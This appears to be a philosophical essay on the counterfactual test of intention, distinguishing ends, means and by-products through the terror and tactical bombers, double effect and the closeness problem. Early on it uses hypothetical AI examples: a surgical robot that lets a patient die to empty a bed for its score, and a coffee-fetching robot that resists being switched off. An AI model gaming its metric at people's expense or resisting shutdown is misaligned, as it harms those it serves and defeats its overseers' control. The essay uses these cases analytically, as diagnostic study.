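# The counterfactual test of intention and the sorting of AI harms into ends, means and by-products

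## What the test asks and what it is meant to sort

The counterfactual test of intention is a way to decide whether an agent intended a harm that it caused. We suppose that the harm had not occurred and ask whether the agent's plan would still have succeeded. The agent intended the harm if the plan would have failed at least in part, and the harm was a by-product if the plan would have succeeded just as well. Philosophers developed the test for human beings, mostly in arguments about war, medicine and criminal law, and computer scientists have more recently written versions of it for artificial agents.

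*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) includes a case that illustrates why people might want to test a machine's intentions. A robotic surgeon removes brain tumours. One patient has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The robot operates, and the patient dies. In the original story, the robot was trying to save the patient. The story could be changed so that the hospital scores the robot on how many intensive-care beds are empty at midnight, and the robot operates because a death would empty one. In a third version, training has left the robot pursuing patients' deaths for no further reason. The incision, the bleeding and the time of death could be identical in all three versions, in which case watching the operation would not distinguish them.

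The people responsible for the robot need to know which version they have, because each needs a different repair. Better instruments would help the robot that was trying to save its patient, but stopping the robot that wanted the bed would take a different scoring rule. Neither repair would fix the robot that pursued the death itself. Ward and colleagues point out that deception, manipulation, legal responsibility and blame all depend on the idea of intention, and that machine-learning researchers often avoid the word because nobody has settled what it means for a machine. For this reason, some researchers have defined lying in language models without mentioning intent, although lying traditionally includes an intention to deceive.

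### Ends, means and by-products

An end is a result the agent pursues for its own sake. A means is a result the agent brings about because it helps produce something else the agent wants. A by-product is any other result of the agent's action, whether or not the agent foresaw it. An agent intends its ends and means; lawyers call this direct intention.

An agent intends its means as well as its ends. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, imagines a government that sets out to destroy an ethnic group only because doing so will make it popular enough to win re-election. The government intends the destruction, though only as a means to re-election. A milder example in Ward and colleagues is a robot built to fetch coffee. It acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on, but it cannot fetch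 coffee if it is switched off, so its resistance is a means. Their example of a by-product is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the same fire. Bob knew the car would burn, but his insurance claim did not depend on it.

The test concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which depends on the agent's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from two other uses of the word that the test does not cover: intention for the future (a plan to finish a piece of work by the end of the month) and intentional action (typing these words on purpose).

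### Foreseeing and wanting

A person can foresee a harm with certainty without intending it. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff discusses the real case of Barrett, who tried to free his Fenian friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and a court convicted Barrett of murder on the ground that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen, because he wanted a hole in the wall and would still have made one even if everyone nearby had survived.

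An agent can also intend a result without expecting it. A marksman who fires at a distant target, thinking he will probably miss, still intends to hit it. Duff requires only that the agent believe there is some chance of success. High or low confidence that a result will follow is therefore no sign of whether the agent intended it.

Wanting is harder to distinguish from intending, because "want" has two senses. Someone with toothache who goes to the dentist reluctantly does not want to go in one sense, but in another she does, since going is how she gets rid of the pain. Duff distinguishes what a person wants for itself from what she wants only because of what it will bring. In the wider sense, which covers both, people want whatever they intend.

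The reverse does not hold. In Duff's example, a lecturer gives a failing grade to an essay by a student called Pat. He knows the grade will hurt her, and he is pleased that it will because she has annoyed him all term. He may still be giving it only because the essay deserves it, though he may also be lying about this, perhaps to himself. If that is his only reason, Pat's hurt is a welcome by-product. Kamm makes a similar point about hatred. A man sets out to kill one member of a group he hates, and takes no care to avoid harming the others because he hates them too. Some of the others die. His hatred explains his carelessness, and he may be much to blame for it, but he did not act in order to kill the others.

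### The two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. In Jonathan Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980), a terror bomber intends to kill ten thousand civilians in order to lower the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory and confidently expects the raid to kill ten thousand civilians as well. Bennett keeps the numbers and probabilities equal so that only the intention differs. McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) makes the cases even more alike by having both pilots bomb the same military facility, which is next to a children's hospital. They make the same movements, cause the same immediate destruction and have the same final end, which is victory. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber hits it only because the explosion will be big enough to bring down the hospital.

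Neither pilot wants dead civilians for their own sake, and both know the civilians will die, so neither of those facts will separate them. The test question does: if the raid had gone ahead and no civilian had died, would the bomber's plan have failed? For the terror bomber it would, since without deaths there is no terror and no surrender. The tactical bomber would have destroyed his factory regardless. The deaths were a means for the terror bomber and a by-product for the tactical bomber. (Philosophers differ over the exact wording of the question, and some object that the terror bomber needed only apparent deaths; both matters come later.)

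A question of this kind is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if some fact had been different. "If the match had been wet, it would not have lit" is a counterfactual statement. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so answering the question requires knowing what depended on what. For the bombers, that means knowing what each was counting on.

Asking the pilots how they feel can't replace the test, because their feelings are too similar. The terror bomber will be glad to hear that many civilians have died, but Bennett observes that the tactical bomber will be glad too, because a raid that killed few people probably missed the factory. Each would also gladly have reached his goal without the deaths. What they do when things go wrong is a better sign. Bennett asks his listener to imagine being the one civilian whom each pilot expects to kill, and then staggering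 out of the rubble alive. The tactical bomber may rejoice, but the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb. Bennett did not think this made the terror bomber morally worse, since both men had steered skilfully towards that civilian's death for as long as they had any reason to. But the difference matters a good deal for predicting what an agent will do next.

Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, objects that the story does not say what each pilot believes about cause and effect. If both think that killing the children would win the war, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to do it. If only the terror bomber thinks so, the tactical bomber might have done the same had he shared the belief. The objection is strongest against those who want to praise the tactical bomber. To sort harms, we need only specify what each pilot believed and was relying on when he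 flew, and accept that the answer applies to that raid and not to his character in general.

The test developed around the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a by-product of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may lawfully kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. A traditional formulation sets four conditions: the act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, and the reason for permitting the bad effect must be grave enough. Applying the second and third conditions requires a test of which effects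 the agent intended. According to McMahan, moral philosophers broadly accepted the doctrine until about forty years before he wrote, and by 2009 it was probably a minority view. One can use the test without accepting the doctrine. Bennett agreed that the terror bomber intends the deaths and the tactical bomber does not, but spent much of his lecture arguing that this makes no moral difference.

### Two questions, in order

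The bomber question separates what an agent intended from what it did not. It does not separate ends from means, because a plan fails without its end just as surely as it fails without a necessary means. A full sorting therefore takes two questions:

1. Did the plan need the harm? If it did not, the harm was a by-product and there is nothing more to ask.
2. If it did, would the agent still have wanted the harm had nothing further come of it? If so, the harm was an end. If not, it was only a means.

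The first question is what would be left of the plan without the harm. The second is whether the agent would still have a reason to cause the harm if it would not bring about its intended results. If a terror bomber had known that the enemy government would fight on whatever happened to its civilians, he would have had no reason to kill them, so their deaths were a means. A bomber who hated those civilians and wanted them dead would have flown anyway, so their deaths were an end. If he also hoped to win the war by killing them, their deaths were a means as well, but anybody hoping to stop him most needs to know that they were an end, because surrender would not be enough.

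The same two questions distinguish the three surgical robots. The robot that was trying to save its patient did not need the death, which ruined its plan. The bed-clearing robot needed the death but would not have wanted it if the bed had stayed occupied. The last robot needed the death and would have wanted it whether or not it emptied a bed.

The order of the questions matters in cases like that of Pat's lecturer. If he is asked the second question first, he may truthfully answer that he would be pleased to see Pat hurt even if nothing came of it, which would make her hurt look like his end. But he was marking an essay, and he would have done what he set out to do even if Pat had shrugged off the grade. Asking first whether the plan needed the harm avoids counting a by-product he would welcome as an end.

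The plan also doesn't have to depend entirely on the harm. Duff counts a result as intended if its absence would make the action at least a partial failure. Kamm likewise asks whether the absence would give the agent some reason not to act, which other reasons may outweigh. A state might bomb a barracks partly to destroy it and partly to drive out the people living nearby. If it learned that they would stay, it might still go ahead, but it would have lost one of its reasons for bombing, which is enough to show that it intended to drive them out.

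### What the answer leaves open

Whether an agent intended a harm has no bearing on how bad or how likely the harm was. Ten thousand people die in each of Bennett's raids. The examples can make intended harms seem more likely, because a terror raid could hardly work without killing anyone, while a factory raid might by luck kill nobody. Bennett calls this an accident of the example, and Kamm states the test with the probability of the outcome held constant.

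Most of the confusion arises over blame, which does not depend only on whether a harm was intended. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend the twelve deaths, but adds that if Barrett was certain his bomb would kill, he was fully responsible for them. In a starker case, from the philosophy paper *Contrastive Intentions*, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben finds a family inside and does not wish to kill anyone, but he carries on because he wants the money. His fee depends only on the house filling with gas, so the deaths are a by-product, but that hardly excuses him. By contrast, a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life causes the loss of the leg as a means, and nobody need blame her for it. Even defenders of double effect do not hold that every unintended harm is permitted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who treats the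 pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might intend only to relieve the pain, and he would still have no justification.

Writers on artificial agents also separate blame from intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define degree of blameworthiness without reference to intention, which they define separately. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, worries that a narrow definition of intent lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended. Criminal law places such outcomes in the category of oblique intention, a term that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. It covers results that the agent expected but that did not motivate it to act. Ashton proposes that definitions of intent for algorithms include this category too. If a system reliably kills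 people as a by-product, its operator has a serious problem whether or not the test classes the deaths as intended.

Another reason to sort harms before judging them is that disapproval can affect the sorting. Research by Joshua Knobe, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more ready to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver steers a runaway trolley onto a track where a workman is standing. The workman's death tends to look like a by-product if the driver did it to spare five people on the other track, but people may feel inclined to say that he intended the death if he did it to spare a rare wildflower. In both cases, whatever the driver wanted to spare would have been just as safe if the second track had been empty.

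## Choosing which counterfactual to ask

The two bombers are easy to sort because almost any sensible counterfactual question about the civilian deaths separates them. Other cases are harder, and the verdict can depend on how we word the question. There are three main versions:

- The failure test, from Duff, asks whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the harm had not occurred.
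- The belief test, from Bennett, asks whether the agent would have been less likely to act if it had believed that the harm would not occur.
- The guarantee test, from work on causal models, asks whether some other action would have become at least as good for the agent if the harm had been certain whatever it did.

In the failure and belief tests, we remove the harm, whereas in the guarantee test, we suppose that the harm will happen without the agent's action and check whether the agent still has a reason to act. The two approaches often give the same answer, but not always.

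### Taking the harm away

Duff explains the failure test through the real case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it, hoping to frighten her into leaving town. If the house had not caught fire, Mrs Hyam would have failed. If it had burned without frightening Mrs Booth, Mrs Hyam would have succeeded in setting fire to a house but failed to frighten anyone. She also needed the fire to put people in danger, because the danger was what would frighten Mrs Booth. She foresaw that someone would probably die, but her plan would have worked just as well if everybody had escaped unhurt. By the failure test, she intended the fire, the danger and the fright, and the deaths were a by-product.

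We have to judge failure by what the agent believed when it acted. Duff considers a man who writes to Pat for money, pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter and sends the money anyway. Duff argues that the man intended to deceive Pat, even though he got the money without deceiving her, because when he posted the letter he thought he would get nothing unless she believed it. The answer would be different if he had been counting on her generosity as a fallback, because his plan would then have been to get the money with a letter that either fooled Pat or moved her to pity.

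Bennett asks about the decision to act rather than whether the act would succeed. He follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain their behaviour. If so, we can identify an intention by asking whether the behaviour would change if a belief were different. For the bombers, we ask whether each would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die.

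Bennett noticed that this question is ambiguous. A pilot who believed that nobody would die would presumably have other new beliefs too, and the answer depends on which ones. Suppose we change only the belief about the deaths and whatever follows logically from it. The terror bomber then believes that nobody will die but still expects enemy morale to collapse, so he flies. The tactical bomber also flies, so the question does not distinguish between them.

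Suppose instead that each pilot revises every belief that his views about cause and effect would lead him to revise. The terror bomber concludes that morale will hold, and he stays at home. The tactical bomber is sure that no raid could destroy the factory without killing civilians, so if nobody is going to die, he infers that his bombs will not destroy it. He stays at home as well, and the question again fails to distinguish the two pilots.

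Bennett solves this by letting each pilot revise only his beliefs about what the deaths would have caused. Bennett calls this reasoning downstream. The deaths would have caused the collapse in morale, so the terror bomber stops expecting a collapse and calls off the raid. The tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, because its destruction didn't depend on the deaths, so he flies.

Other wordings need the same care. Kamm (2004) states a common form of the test in *Failures of Just War Theory*. We imagine that the act does no harm while everything else stays the same, and ask whether a rational agent would then have any reason not to act. If we take "everything else" literally, it includes the collapse in morale, so the terror bomber has no reason to hold back. The phrase therefore has to exclude the effects of the harm.

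Bennett thought that the need to look downstream and not upstream made it harder to believe that the difference between the pilots mattered morally. We can still use the test if we only want to sort harms, but we need to know what the agent thought would cause what.

### Making the harm certain

Suppose another squadron is certain to kill the same civilians whether or not the terror bomber flies. He would get the terror he wants without the risk or the fuel, so staying home is at least as good for him as flying. By the guarantee test, he intended the deaths. The factory that the tactical bomber wants to destroy will still be standing, so he has as much reason to fly as before, and by the same test the deaths are a by-product.

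Here we compare the other action, with the harm supplied, to the original action as the agent expected it to go, not as it would look if the harm were certain.

Some invented numbers show why taking the harm away and supplying it usually lead to the same verdict. Say that the terror is worth 10 to the bomber and that flying costs him 4. He expects to gain 6 by flying and 0 by staying at home. If we take the deaths away, flying is worth minus 4, so he stays at home. If we supply them, staying at home is worth 10 and flying only 6, so he stays at home again. Either way, the question comes down to whether the raid would have been worth its cost for the sake of anything other than the deaths. This is true whenever the harm is worth the same to the agent however it comes about and whatever else happens. (If the rest of the raid were worth exactly its cost, the bomber would be indifferent, and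 the two tests could differ over the tie.)

### A surgeon, a wallet and a party

Duff describes a surgeon whose patient will die without an operation and will probably die during it. She operates and he dies. She expected his death, but it meant her plan had failed, so by the failure test she did not intend it. The belief test gives the same result, because she would have been even more willing to operate if she had believed he would survive the operation. The belief must be about whether he would survive the operation. If she had believed he would live with or without it, she would have left him alone, and a careless reading of the test would make his death look intended. His death is also a by-product under the guarantee test, because she would rather perform an operation that might save him than leave him alone with his death assured.

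Duff contrasts the surgeon with a terrorist who plants a bomb and then gives a warning, but someone dies anyway. The terrorist wanted to explode the bomb without killing anyone if possible, so the death is a partial failure for her too, although preventing death was not her main purpose. We can therefore use the failure test to find out whether a by-product was irrelevant to the agent's plan or ran against it, but not whether the agent took enough care. Duff thinks that whether the terrorist killed intentionally depends partly on whether she took enough care.

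The belief test and the guarantee test both fail when an agent has two reasons that are each sufficient. In Duff's example, a man returns a lost wallet to get the reward he expects. He also thinks people should return lost property, and he would have returned the wallet for that reason alone. If he had believed there was no reward, he would have been no less likely to return it, so the belief test misses his intention to get the reward. The guarantee test misses it too, because even if he would get the reward whatever he did, he would still return the wallet so that its owner had it back.

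Duff replies that the man's full intention was to get the reward or return the property, and that he would not have acted if he had expected to do neither. This explains his behaviour but creates a problem for the failure test. If he wanted only one or the other, an unrewarded return is a complete success, so by that test he did not intend to get the reward. Duff's allowance for partial failure offers a better answer. The man went to collect a reward and came back without one, so the trip failed as an attempt to get the reward.

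The belief and guarantee tests can show that the man intended the reward if we change both results together. If he expected no reward and also expected the wallet to get lost on the way, he would not set out. If someone guaranteed him both the reward and the wallet's safe return, he could stay at home. But changing both results also picks out reasons that could have moved the agent but that he did not act on. Another man might return the wallet purely out of honesty, without thinking about the reward, although it would have been enough to move him if he had been less honest. All his counterfactual choices would match those of the man who wanted both. Roughley makes the general point in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* that what someone would have chosen in other circumstances does not change what she actually chose, using the example of Gill, who drinks gin to get drunk and accepts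 that she may have a hangover.

The belief and guarantee tests give opposite results in one of Kamm's cases. A host wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. The party will leave a mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to help. She gives the party because they will help clean up, but not in order to get the cleaning done, since without a party there would be nothing to clean. Kamm uses the case to distinguish acting because of an effect from acting in order to produce it.

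Suppose the fun is worth 5 to the host, the mess is worth minus 8, and the cleaning is worth 8 because it undoes the mess. The party is then worth 5 overall, and having no party is worth 0. If we take the cleaning away, the party is worth 5 minus 8, or minus 3, and she calls it off. By the belief test, she intended the cleaning.

Now suppose that the friends will come round and clean whatever she does. If she gives no party, they clean a tidy house, which is worth nothing to her. Having no party is still worth 0 and the party is still worth 5, so she gives it. By the guarantee test, she did not intend the cleaning. It would be a mistake to value the cleaning at 8 when there is no mess. Having no party would then be worth 8, more than the party, and the cleaning would count as intended. That value would be right only for a host who enjoyed watching her friends clean.

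The failure test gives no clear answer. The friends had fun, so it succeeded as a party. But if nobody helps, the host ends the night worse off than if she had never invited them, and she might well call it a failure. Duff's treatment of a similar case suggests that he would too. He imagines a gunman who shoots at Pat from 200 yards to avoid being caught by the police, although he would be more likely to hit her from closer. Duff says that the gunman wants to kill Pat and not get caught. By the same reasoning, the host wants to have fun and not be stuck with the mess. The party also shows that "she acted in order to bring it about" and "she acted because she believed it might come about" raise different questions, though Duff treats them as two ways of putting the same question to a jury.

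| Result | Failure test | Belief test | Guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths (terror bomber) | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Civilian deaths (tactical bomber) | By-product | By-product | By-product |
| Patient's death (surgeon) | By-product | By-product | By-product |
| Reward (man with two sufficient reasons) | Intended, if partial failure counts | Not intended | Not intended |
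| Cleaning (party host) | Depends on whether a clean house was part of the aim | Intended | By-product |

The guarantee test gives the right answer about the party, because the cleaning removes an objection to the party but is not its purpose. The case shows that we should ask what a plan needed a harm for, as well as whether it needed the harm at all. A harm is a means if the plan needs it to produce the result the agent wants, but it is a by-product on which the agent relies if the plan needs it only to be worth carrying out, as the host's party needs the cleaning.

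The difference matters more when the effect is bad. Suppose a company would make 5 from a new quarry. The dust would bring lawsuits from the neighbours costing 8, but it will also drive them out before they can sue. The company opens the quarry only because it expects them to leave. It would still have opened the quarry if they were already leaving for another reason, so it did not open it in order to drive them out. The neighbours may not care much about the distinction, and the company may be just as much to blame. But the belief test is useful to them because it reveals that the company would give up the quarry if it expected them to stay and sue.

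### Whether "failure" assumes the answer

One objection to the failure test is that it is circular. To find out what the agent intended, we ask whether the action would have failed, but an action fails only if it does not achieve what the agent intended. Duff himself writes, "My intentions determine what will count as the success or failure of my action." It is hard to see how we could recognise the failure without already knowing the intention.

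But we can often recognise failure without naming the intention first. An agent whose action has failed tends to try again, repair the damage or give up. Bennett's terror bomber, unlike his tactical bomber, has a reason to drop another bomb when he sees a survivor. Another sign comes from Duff's own account, on which someone who acts to bring about a result would switch to a much more efficient way of getting it if she saw one. Mrs Hyam would have left the petrol at home if she had known a much better way to frighten Mrs Booth out of town, but not if she had known a much better way to kill her. We can know both facts before we decide what to call her intention.

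The objection has more force when we have no such evidence. We then have to guess what would have counted as success, and the test's result just restates that guess. Duff's habit of rewriting the intention makes this easier. He says that the man in the wallet case wanted either of two things, and that the gunman wanted one thing without another. Both descriptions are plausible, but we could write a similar one to fit almost any behaviour. We should accept a rewritten intention only if it also predicts something we did not use to write it, such as how the gunman would behave if he knew that the police could never trace him.

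The belief and guarantee tests do not use the word "failure" and concern only what the agent would have chosen. They still require knowing what the agent believed and wanted, so they are no easier to apply to a stranger, but they do not presuppose the answer.

### Whether the bombers share their beliefs

Di Nucci's complaint that the bomber story leaves out the pilots' beliefs also bears on the choice of test. *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* works through the possibilities. Each pilot may or may not believe that killing children will weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying munitions will, which makes sixteen combinations. In twelve, at least one pilot is irrational, because he pursues a plan he does not expect to work. In one of the remaining four, both pilots believe that both methods work. In the other three, their beliefs differ.

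Di Nucci uses this to pose a dilemma for the doctrine of double effect. If the two pilots have the same beliefs, we may be condemning the terror bomber simply for aiming at children when he thought that aiming at munitions would work just as well. If their beliefs differ, that may be the only difference between him and the tactical bomber.

When the beliefs differ completely, so that each pilot believes only in his own method, sorting the deaths is straightforward. Without the deaths, the terror bomber has no way to weaken the enemy, while the tactical bomber's plan still works. The tactical bomber might have become a terror bomber if he had held other views about how to win wars, but supposing this changes his whole picture of cause and effect, whereas the belief test changes only one expected result. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman,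 who allows that his two bombers may differ only in the options open to them. The tactical bomber might be willing to bomb for terror if he had no other target. That willingness is relevant to planning his next mission, but it does not change what he intended on this one.

When the pilots' beliefs are the same, the problem is more serious than Di Nucci's argument about blame suggests. Suppose both pilots think either loss would make the enemy surrender, and both know the bombs will destroy the plant and kill the children. If we take the deaths away, the loss of the plant still brings surrender, so both pilots fly, and by the belief test the deaths are a by-product for both. If we guarantee the deaths, the enemy will surrender without a raid, so both pilots can stay at home, and by the guarantee test both intended the deaths. The tests give opposite results, and neither distinguishes one pilot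 from the other.

Di Nucci asks how two people with the same motives and beliefs could differ in intention, and he notes that this question is central to Bratman's theory. Bratman answers that intentions are commitments, over and above wants and beliefs, and that they affect what people go on to think and do.

### What an intention makes an agent do

Roughley summarises the three roles Bratman gives intention. Someone who intends a result ought to work out how to bring it about, forming further intentions along the way. She ought not to form intentions that conflict with it, and she ought to try to bring it about. These are standards for a rational agent, but most agents meet them often enough for us to use them as evidence of what an agent intends.

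The two pilots have the same beliefs, but they differ in what they need to find out, what else they can agree to, and what they do if the children move. A pilot who has settled on killing the children has to find out when the school is full. He can't also agree to drop leaflets telling families to leave, and if the children move to another building, he has a reason to change course and follow them. A pilot who has settled on destroying the plant has to find out how thick its roof is. He can agree to the leaflets as long as they don't alert the plant's defenders, and if the children move, he will bomb the plant anyway. As Bratman argues, the second pilot is not disposed to work out how to kill the children, or to keep trying to kill them if he could destroy the plant without doing so.

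The same check may also distinguish a man who returns a wallet partly for the reward from one who never thought about the reward, which we could not do from their counterfactual choices. A man who wants the reward as well as to do an honest deed will find out how to claim it, and he will not post the wallet through the owner's door without leaving his name. A man who never thought about the reward might.

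In the party case, we need to consider each of the host's actions separately. If she simply expects her friends to help, the cleaning plays none of the three roles. She does not plan for it or turn down other plans to protect it. If she starts to doubt them and asks two friends to stay behind, she is now trying to get the house clean. She asks them for that purpose, but her reason for giving the party has not changed. The guarantee test gives the same result when we apply it to the right action. If the cleaning were certain anyway, she would have no need to ask, but she would still give the party. Similarly, the quarry company may open the quarry without aiming to drive anyone out, but if the neighbours stay and it starts running its dustiest machines at night to get rid of them, it then intends to drive them out.

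Roughley objects that Bratman describes what follows from an intention without explaining what an intention is. He thinks an intention normally comes from a decision, and that someone who chooses a package intends all of it. Bratman points out that the tactical bomber would not pursue the children separately. Roughley replies that the bomber could drop the package if its parts turned out to be separable, and that until then he intends both parts together. In Roughley's view, the agent aims only at the part of the package that he takes to justify choosing the whole. That also makes the fun the host's aim and the cleaning something she accepts, or welcomes. We don't need to choose between the two accounts here. We can use Roughley's to work out what to ask an agent that can explain its decision, and Bratman's to work out what to look for in one that can't or won't.

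Bratman's roles are a poor guide to intention when the agent has had little to plan. A pilot whose commander gives him the target, the hour and the route has no need to look up school hours or reject leaflets. If he did neither, that is only weak evidence that he did not intend the deaths, and it is better to look at the commander's planning.

### Matching the question to the evidence

The failure test is the best choice when someone defined success in advance, for example in an order or a contract. It then avoids most of the circularity, because the person applying the test does not set the standard. It is also the only one of the three tests that readily detects a result that was one of several sufficient reasons for acting.

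The belief test suits an agent that has left a good record of what it expected, or one that we can question and have some grounds to believe. We should change only the agent's beliefs about what the harm would cause. If the agent would then not have acted, we should also check whether it needed the harm to get what it wanted or only to make the action worthwhile.

The guarantee test suits an agent whose preferences we know well enough to compare its options, as with the host's numbers. It also suits an agent whose goals we don't know but whose situation we can change, because we can guarantee the outcome in advance and watch whether the agent still acts. We need to be sure that the agent values the outcome as much when it is guaranteed as when the agent has to bring it about, or explain why it doesn't.

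When the evidence allows, it is worth testing both counterfactuals, taking the harm away and supplying it. If the agent would change course either way, it probably intended the harm. If it would stop only when we take the harm away, it was probably relying on a by-product. If it would stop only when we supply the harm, the harm alone could have achieved the agent's goal, but the agent may have been counting on something else. If neither change would make a difference, the harm is either a by-product or one of several sufficient reasons. In these last two cases, it helps to check whether the agent planned for the harm, turned down options that would have prevented it, or kept trying when it did not happen.

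## Choosing how to describe the harm

All three tests require us to put a description of the harm into the question. So far we have described the harm in the terror raid as "the civilians die", and on that description the bomber intended it. Bennett pointed out that a slightly different description gives a different answer. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. If they all got up unhurt the day after the surrender, his plan would still have worked, because it required them only to seem dead until then, not to die.

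A harm usually comes with something closely connected to it, and the agent's plan may have needed only that. For example, the plan may have needed a person's body to stop moving, but not the person's death. Deciding whether the agent also intended the harm is what philosophers call the closeness problem.

### How the deaths drop out of the plan

Bennett argues that people can intend only a kind of event, because nobody can have in mind a particular death that has not happened yet. A kind of event can have parts, and someone who intends the whole must intend each part. Dying has two parts: the body stops working, and it never starts again. The bomber needs the first part because it will convince the enemy. He is sure the second part will happen but has no use for it. If he had believed that the civilians would revive after the surrender, he would have been just as likely to fly the raid. By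 the belief test, he intended only the first part, which is less than death.

Bennett gives a harmless example with the same structure to show that this isn't a trick. A politician breaks up a trade union to stop it calling a strike in December. He is sure it will never re-form, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. It seems right to say that he intended the union to be broken up for December and merely foresaw that it would stay that way. So we can't escape the argument by refusing to divide a lasting change into "for now" and "afterwards", because we would lose the sensible answer about the union too.

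A result is not intended just because it is certain. If it were, the tactical bomber would intend the deaths near the factory he bombs too. So the certainty that the dead will not revive does not show that their deaths were intended.

Changing to another test doesn't help either. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines that the civilians hide in deep shelters until after the surrender and that their government never finds out. The terror raid still succeeds, so the failure test counts the deaths as a by-product. The guarantee test has the same problem if the civilians will die whatever the bomber does, but the enemy will not hear about it until the war is over. Those deaths are no use to him, so he still has to fly. When another squadron was certain to kill the civilians, he could stay at home only because its raid would also have terrorized the enemy.

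The same reasoning works on almost any killing. We ask what the death did for the killer, and what minimal state of the victim would have done the same. The victim could usually have been in that state without dying.

The best-known example is in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A party of potholers lets a fat man lead the way out of a cave. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them explaining that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to get him out of the way. She thought this ridiculous. But they did only need him out of the way, and they would have been just as satisfied if he had landed alive on the grass outside.

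In McMahan's self-defence case, the only way to stop a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. The defence would succeed even if the attacker collapsed and lived, so his death is a by-product. McMahan finds this strict answer quite plausible here, and Aquinas's followers have long relied on something like it.

Foot also contrasts merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get orders for graves. She says the gravediggers intend the deaths and the merchants do not. But the gravediggers need only the orders, and a family would place one if it wrongly believed its grandmother was dead. Similarly, a man who poisons his uncle for an inheritance needs only to convince whoever pays it out that his uncle is dead.

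McMahan concludes that a plan very rarely requires, in the strictest sense, that someone die. The main exceptions are the plans of killers who want their victims dead for no further reason, such as the surgical robot that pursued its patients' deaths. Under a strict reading of the test, therefore, most harms that are ends still count as ends, but most deaths that looked like means count as by-products.

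Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, objects that Bennett has left out a step. The terror bomber needs the civilians to appear dead, and so needs a way to make them appear so. He could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose killing, which is therefore a means to the appearance. This is a fair point, but Bennett could still reply that the state of the bodies after the raid convinces the enemy, and that the fact that the civilians never recover adds nothing to this.

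Delaney's objection does not apply to a case he credits to Mark Johnston, which David Lewis independently devised in a similar form. The enemy's leaders are in a fortress where their only news comes from screens showing whether a nuclear weapon has exploded over one of their cities. They will surrender as soon as they see an explosion. The deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender, not even by making anyone appear dead. All three tests class the deaths as a by-product, although most people would put this bomber with the terror bomber.

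### Accepting the strict answer

Some philosophers accept these results. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle developed a strict account of intention as part of their work on natural law, and Lawrence Masek has also defended one. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains that an agent who decides to act adopts a proposal, which contains the end and whatever means the agent thinks it needs. Everything else is a by-product, even if the agent is certain of it and could not have avoided it. Her example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. His death is a by-product because he needs his body to absorb the shrapnel but does not need to die.

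The best argument for the strict answer is consistency. If the soldier's death is a by-product because he did not need it, we can't say the terror bomber intended deaths he did not need. The strict answer also helps us work out what would change an agent's behaviour. The woman with the flame-thrower would have no reason to burn her attacker if she had an equally effective stun gun, but a stun gun would be no use to a killer who needed the death.

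The strict answer is also less lenient than it sounds, because it still implies that the terror bomber intended to wreck the bodies of thousands of people. Moschella's theory forbids intentional damage to life and health, so she could condemn his raid without settling whether he intended the deaths. She also holds people responsible for by-products they could have foreseen.

A rule against killing anyone intentionally forbids very little if we read "intentionally" in the strict sense. Johnston's bomber would not even break a rule against intentional injury, because his plan would still work if the explosion hurt nobody. Bennett said he would be "charmed" if the moralists he was criticising accepted these results, but also "astonished".

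### Counting what comes with the means

Another response is that an agent who intends one thing also intends whatever is close enough to it. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would have to say something like this about the potholers, but she left open what "close" means.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that the two things are one, since to put a bullet through a man just is to harm him. Bennett replies that a single act can be intended under one description and not another. If a man pulls a trigger and the shot kills his wife, pulling the trigger may be the same act as killing her, but he may have intended only to pull the trigger. McMahan likewise imagines a pilot who intends to bomb some civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, because he doesn't know that they are among them. The terror bomber and the tactical bomber both know that their victims will die,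 so that knowledge doesn't distinguish them.

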